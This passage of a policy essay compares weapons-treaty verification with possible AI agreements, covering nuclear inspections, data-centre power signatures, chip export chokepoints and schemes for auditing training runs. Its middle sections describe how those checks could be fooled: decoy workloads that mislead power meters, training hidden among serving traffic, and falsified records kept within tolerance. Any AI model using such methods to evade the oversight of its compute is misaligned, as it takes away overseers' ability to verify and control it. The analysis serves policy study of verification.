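Wasil and colleagues compared five security agreements and concluded that inspections were crucial to the agreements that had them, and that the lack of inspections undermined the biological weapons treaty. India's destruction of a chemical weapons stockpile it had once denied having fits this conclusion, as does the long cover-up of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak.

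Nuclear inspection provides better evidence because the rules changed while the weapon stayed the same. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well inspectors have detected violations. The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, at first focused on sites that countries had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly built a bomb despite IAEA inspections. Governments then agreed on stronger rules, called Additional Protocols, which make it much easier for inspectors to visit suspicious undeclared sites. Baker found no known major failure under these rules. Nuclear weapons did not become less useful in the 1990s, so a fall in their military value can't explain the improvement. However, as far as anyone knows, cheats have seldom tested the stronger system, and the record omits any violations that nobody discovered.

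Inspectors have also relied on other people to reveal violations. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA confirmed the violations afterwards. Defectors had similarly exposed the Soviet germ programme. Accurate inspection also does not guarantee that an agreement will last. Wasil and colleagues recount that the IAEA considered Iran still compliant with its 2015 nuclear deal when the United States left it in 2018. Iran began to break its commitments only as American sanctions grew.

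### Weapons that strong armies did not want

The rival explanation is that governments gave up weapons they had little use for. The historian Bret Devereaux defends it in *Collections* (2020), an essay on why strong armies stopped using gas. A soldier's gas mask cost about $270 and a protective suit about $200, less than a rifle, and together they made an enemy's chemical arsenal almost useless. No equally cheap protection exists against high explosives. Gas also slows armies that rely on fast movement, because their own soldiers have to cross the contaminated ground.

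The First World War had already given generals reason to doubt the military value of gas. Only 2 or 3 per cent of soldiers gassed on the Western Front died, according to the Cato Institute, and a wound from a conventional weapon was 10 to 12 times as likely to kill. The British official history concluded that gas had "made war uncomfortable … to no purpose".

Devereaux points out that several armies that gave up gas have refused to give up landmines, cluster munitions or nuclear weapons. Those weapons also cause horror, so horror alone can't explain the difference. His account also fits Iraq and Syria, whose weaker armies used gas on people with little protection. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, likewise find that arms control mostly succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable. They think states comply more because they fear retaliation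 than because a treaty is legally binding.

The Soviet germ programme is the main problem for this explanation, as it was for the similar view of Emery-Xu and colleagues. A weapon's value also depends partly on politics. Devereaux himself lists lost diplomatic support among the drawbacks of using gas, and a treaty or a public campaign can increase that loss.

### Why a few cases cannot settle it

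Governments chose which weapons treaties would include inspections, and they may accept inspectors most readily where they don't much want the weapon. If so, treaties with inspections will have higher compliance even if the inspections achieve nothing.

Suppose there are 20 bans, ten on weapons that governments value little and ten on weapons they value highly. Governments comply with 90 per cent of the first ten and 30 per cent of the second ten, with or without inspectors. They accept inspectors for eight of the low-value weapons and two of the high-value ones. They will then comply with 78 per cent of the inspected bans and 42 per cent of the uninspected ones. Comparing the two figures would suggest that inspectors nearly doubled compliance, although they had no effect.

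The actual record has far fewer than 20 cases, and they differ in the six ways listed in the table. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions fit the pattern less well, because Lamberth and Scharre count them as successes although neither requires formal inspections. But many of the countries that expected to need those weapons never joined.

Low military value probably made governments willing to give up chemical weapons, and inspection made it easier to believe that rivals were doing the same. The nuclear record suggests that inspection can help even when a weapon is valuable, though the strongest inspections apply mainly to countries that have already promised not to build nuclear weapons.

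Neither explanation is very encouraging for AI. Armies already value AI highly, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, so a broad ban would resemble a ban on nuclear weapons more than one on poison gas. If bans depend on inspection, an AI ban would need to cover something inspectors can check.

### What outsiders can see

Koonin thinks inspectors would have no AI facility to inspect. As an example, he says outsiders could not distinguish training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers from running a weather forecast. A model of that size is fairly small by current standards. The table gives rough requirements for 90-day training runs, assuming H100 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

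| Training run | Operations | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion fragments of text | 6 × 10^24 | 2,000 | 3 megawatts |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 6,400 | 9 megawatts |
| 100 times GPT-4 | 2 × 10^27 | 640,000 | 900 megawatts |

A government could hide a 9-megawatt data centre in an industrial district, but could not easily hide one that uses 900 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). Such a site needs large cooling equipment and either its own power plant or heavy transmission lines. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed xAI's earlier site in Memphis from the air with a thermal camera and counted 33 gas turbines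 running.

Koonin's claim that there is no facility to inspect is therefore wrong for the largest training runs. His claim that outsiders can't tell what the chips are doing is better supported. A thermal camera can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that arms control depends partly on how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military form from its civilian one, and on how widely the civilian economy uses it. Inspectors need more access when the two forms look alike, and that access exposes more trade secrets when civilian industry uses the technology widely. An article in War on the Rocks illustrates the theory by comparing a missile silo, which looks like little else, with a fermenter, which may hold beer, vaccine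 or a biological weapon. An AI data centre is more like the fermenter, although it is much easier to find.

The chips are easier to control than the buildings. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Lamberth and Scharre note that controls on chips can work even if some chips get past them, because a violator needs so many. If the makers sold five million a year and 1 per cent went missing, those 50,000 chips could train seven models of GPT-4's size at once, but they would be only about a thirteenth of what the largest training run in the table needs.

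This chokepoint may not last, because export controls encourage manufacturers to develop equipment that doesn't depend on American technology.

### How inspectors could check a training run

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work followed the rules, and they have to establish that nobody did undeclared work, either in a known data centre or in a hidden one. One way to check a known site would go roughly like this:

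1. The developer declares the run and keeps secure records of its code, its data and the model's state at regular intervals.
2. Inspectors choose some intervals at random and repeat them on a small group of computers that both sides trust. If the records are honest, each saved state should lead to the next.
3. They run the agreed safety tests on the finished model.
4. Meters at the site measure physical signs such as power use, from which inspectors estimate how much computing the chips did in total. If the declared work accounts for only 70 per cent of it, the owner has to explain the rest.

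Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the run. If 1 per cent of the intervals were false, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. However, the computers may not reproduce a calculation exactly, so inspectors must decide how large a discrepancy to tolerate, and a skilled cheat could keep false results within that margin.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying.

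Several mediocre layers of verification could together work fairly well. If each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation within a year, the three that rely on people would together have a 66 per cent chance, and all six would have an 88 per cent chance. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, but a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. The speed of detection also matters, because the condition for a stable agreement described earlier gets harder to meet with every round that cheating goes unnoticed, and the Soviet defectors came forward after more than a decade.

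### What tests have shown so far

Nobody has yet shown that the technical layers would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get past the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Many of the devices do not exist yet. The layers that rely on people are closer to being ready, since governments have used them for decades.

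Much work remains before power meters can reliably detect AI training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three rules for recognising training from a site's power use. Each rule misclassified five kinds of non-training work as training in at least 97 per cent of cases. One was a decoy that performed every step of training and then discarded the result. The meter can't detect whether the result was discarded, so an operator caught training a forbidden model could claim to have discarded it.

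A more sensitive probe on the circuit board can distinguish training from ordinary use by the electrical pattern of the step that updates the model, but the decoy also performs that step. Researchers are now collecting harder examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings from Nvidia's H200 chips in which some training is hidden among the work of serving customers.

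These results are a serious problem for power meters used alone, but less so for the whole scheme, because inspectors could also ask for the records of the suspicious run and try to reproduce it. Failing to keep records would itself break the agreement, even if the inspectors never learned what the chips had been doing.

In his nuclear study, Baker is cautiously optimistic about the politics. Almost all countries have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons, so disclosing data centres should be conceivable. He estimates that inspecting them would cost no more than roughly what governments already accept for nuclear inspections. That estimate depends on affordable inspection methods that protect the owners' secrets, and these methods still need research. He also observes that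 every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one, which is a good reason to start with a modest system before a crisis.

Inspection equipment could itself leak a company's models to a rival or give whoever controls it power over everyone's computing. Baker and colleagues suggest that any device able to shut chips down should require the approval of several parties. That would reduce the danger of abuse, but it could let one government block action against itself.

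### Copies, scattered chips and cheaper training

A model is much easier to move than the computers that trained it. At two bytes per parameter, Koonin's 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Meta tried to limit its LLaMA model to approved users, but in 2023 someone leaked it on the message board 4chan. After a leak, an inspector can confirm how the developer trained the model but can't retrieve the copies.

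A developer could also spread the training over many small sites, which would be much harder to find than Colossus 2. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on chips in several countries, linked through the internet. That run used about 300 times less computing than GPT-4's training, so it doesn't show that anyone could train a frontier model this way. Slow connections make larger runs difficult, though better methods could make them easier.

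The computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance also falls over time. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that, for image recognition, it halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If frontier models followed the same trend, a training run that needs 900 megawatts today would need only 9 megawatts in about five years. Governments could keep lowering the threshold for inspection, but the rules would then cover more universities and ordinary businesses, and evasion would get easier. A limit on computing is therefore better at delaying access to a capability than at preventing it permanently.

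Open-weight models may leave even less time. Developers released open equivalents of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 14 and 15 months after the originals. By May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models usually trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If an agreement restrained only the leading closed developers, anyone might soon be able to download a model as capable as theirs.

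The lag might grow if the leaders stopped, because developers of open models learn from what the leaders publish and can train on the answers of the leaders' models. An average lag is also weak evidence about a particular danger, since an open model can match a closed one at mathematics and still be worse at hacking. But inspections would clearly have to cover companies that publish their models, including Chinese companies, and take place before publication.

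### Checking training and checking use

All of these methods work best on training. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, while one person can use the finished model on far less equipment. Lamberth and Scharre therefore consider training the best point to control access to computing. Baker and colleagues also think inspectors could check large-scale deployment, for example by confirming that the model a company offers to millions of customers is the one that passed its safety tests.

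Neither check would reveal what each customer asks. If a chemist asks a hosted model for a route to a nerve agent, the company running it may notice. If she runs an open-weight model on her own machine, she can ask without anyone else knowing, and inspectors looking for large data centres would have no reason to visit her.

Limits on military use are hard to verify because an army can show inspectors a drone that needs a human to approve each shot, then install different software after they leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting things that are harder to change, such as a weapon's size or payload. Governments worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, regardless of which ones carried nuclear warheads. This method wouldn't work for AI that advises commanders or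 helps run nuclear command systems, because such AI has no distinctive shape or size.

Even full access to a model may not reveal whether it is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. AI has no comparable method for finding harmful behaviour before it happens, and interpretability research can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors might confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without knowing whether the limit made anyone safer.

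### What civilians would lose

The chemical ban and DNA screening also cost civilians little, whereas a limit on general-purpose AI could cost them much more, as Koonin warns.

A restriction is worth having if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the benefits it takes away. Suppose that each of three restrictions might prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. A ban on nerve agents that costs civilians $10 million a year is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of disaster by one in a million. A broad limit on AI that costs them $500 billion a year has to reduce that chance by 5 percentage points. A limit that affects only a few enormous training runs and costs $10 billion a year has to reduce it by a tenth of a percentage point. The figures are invented, but they show why the chemical ban could be justified on much weaker evidence of danger than a broad limit on AI would need.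 Someone who thinks a superintelligent system is likely to kill everyone will accept even the broad limit.

Nuclear power is a closer precedent for AI than nerve gas in that countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons kept their power stations and let inspectors check them. The IAEA also helps its members with peaceful uses. An AI agreement could similarly leave existing models in use, inspect the largest training runs and share some of the benefits with countries that join. But a power station can't supply plutonium for a bomb without a separate plant to extract it, whereas a user may be able to turn a general-purpose model to harmful use just by changing the request.
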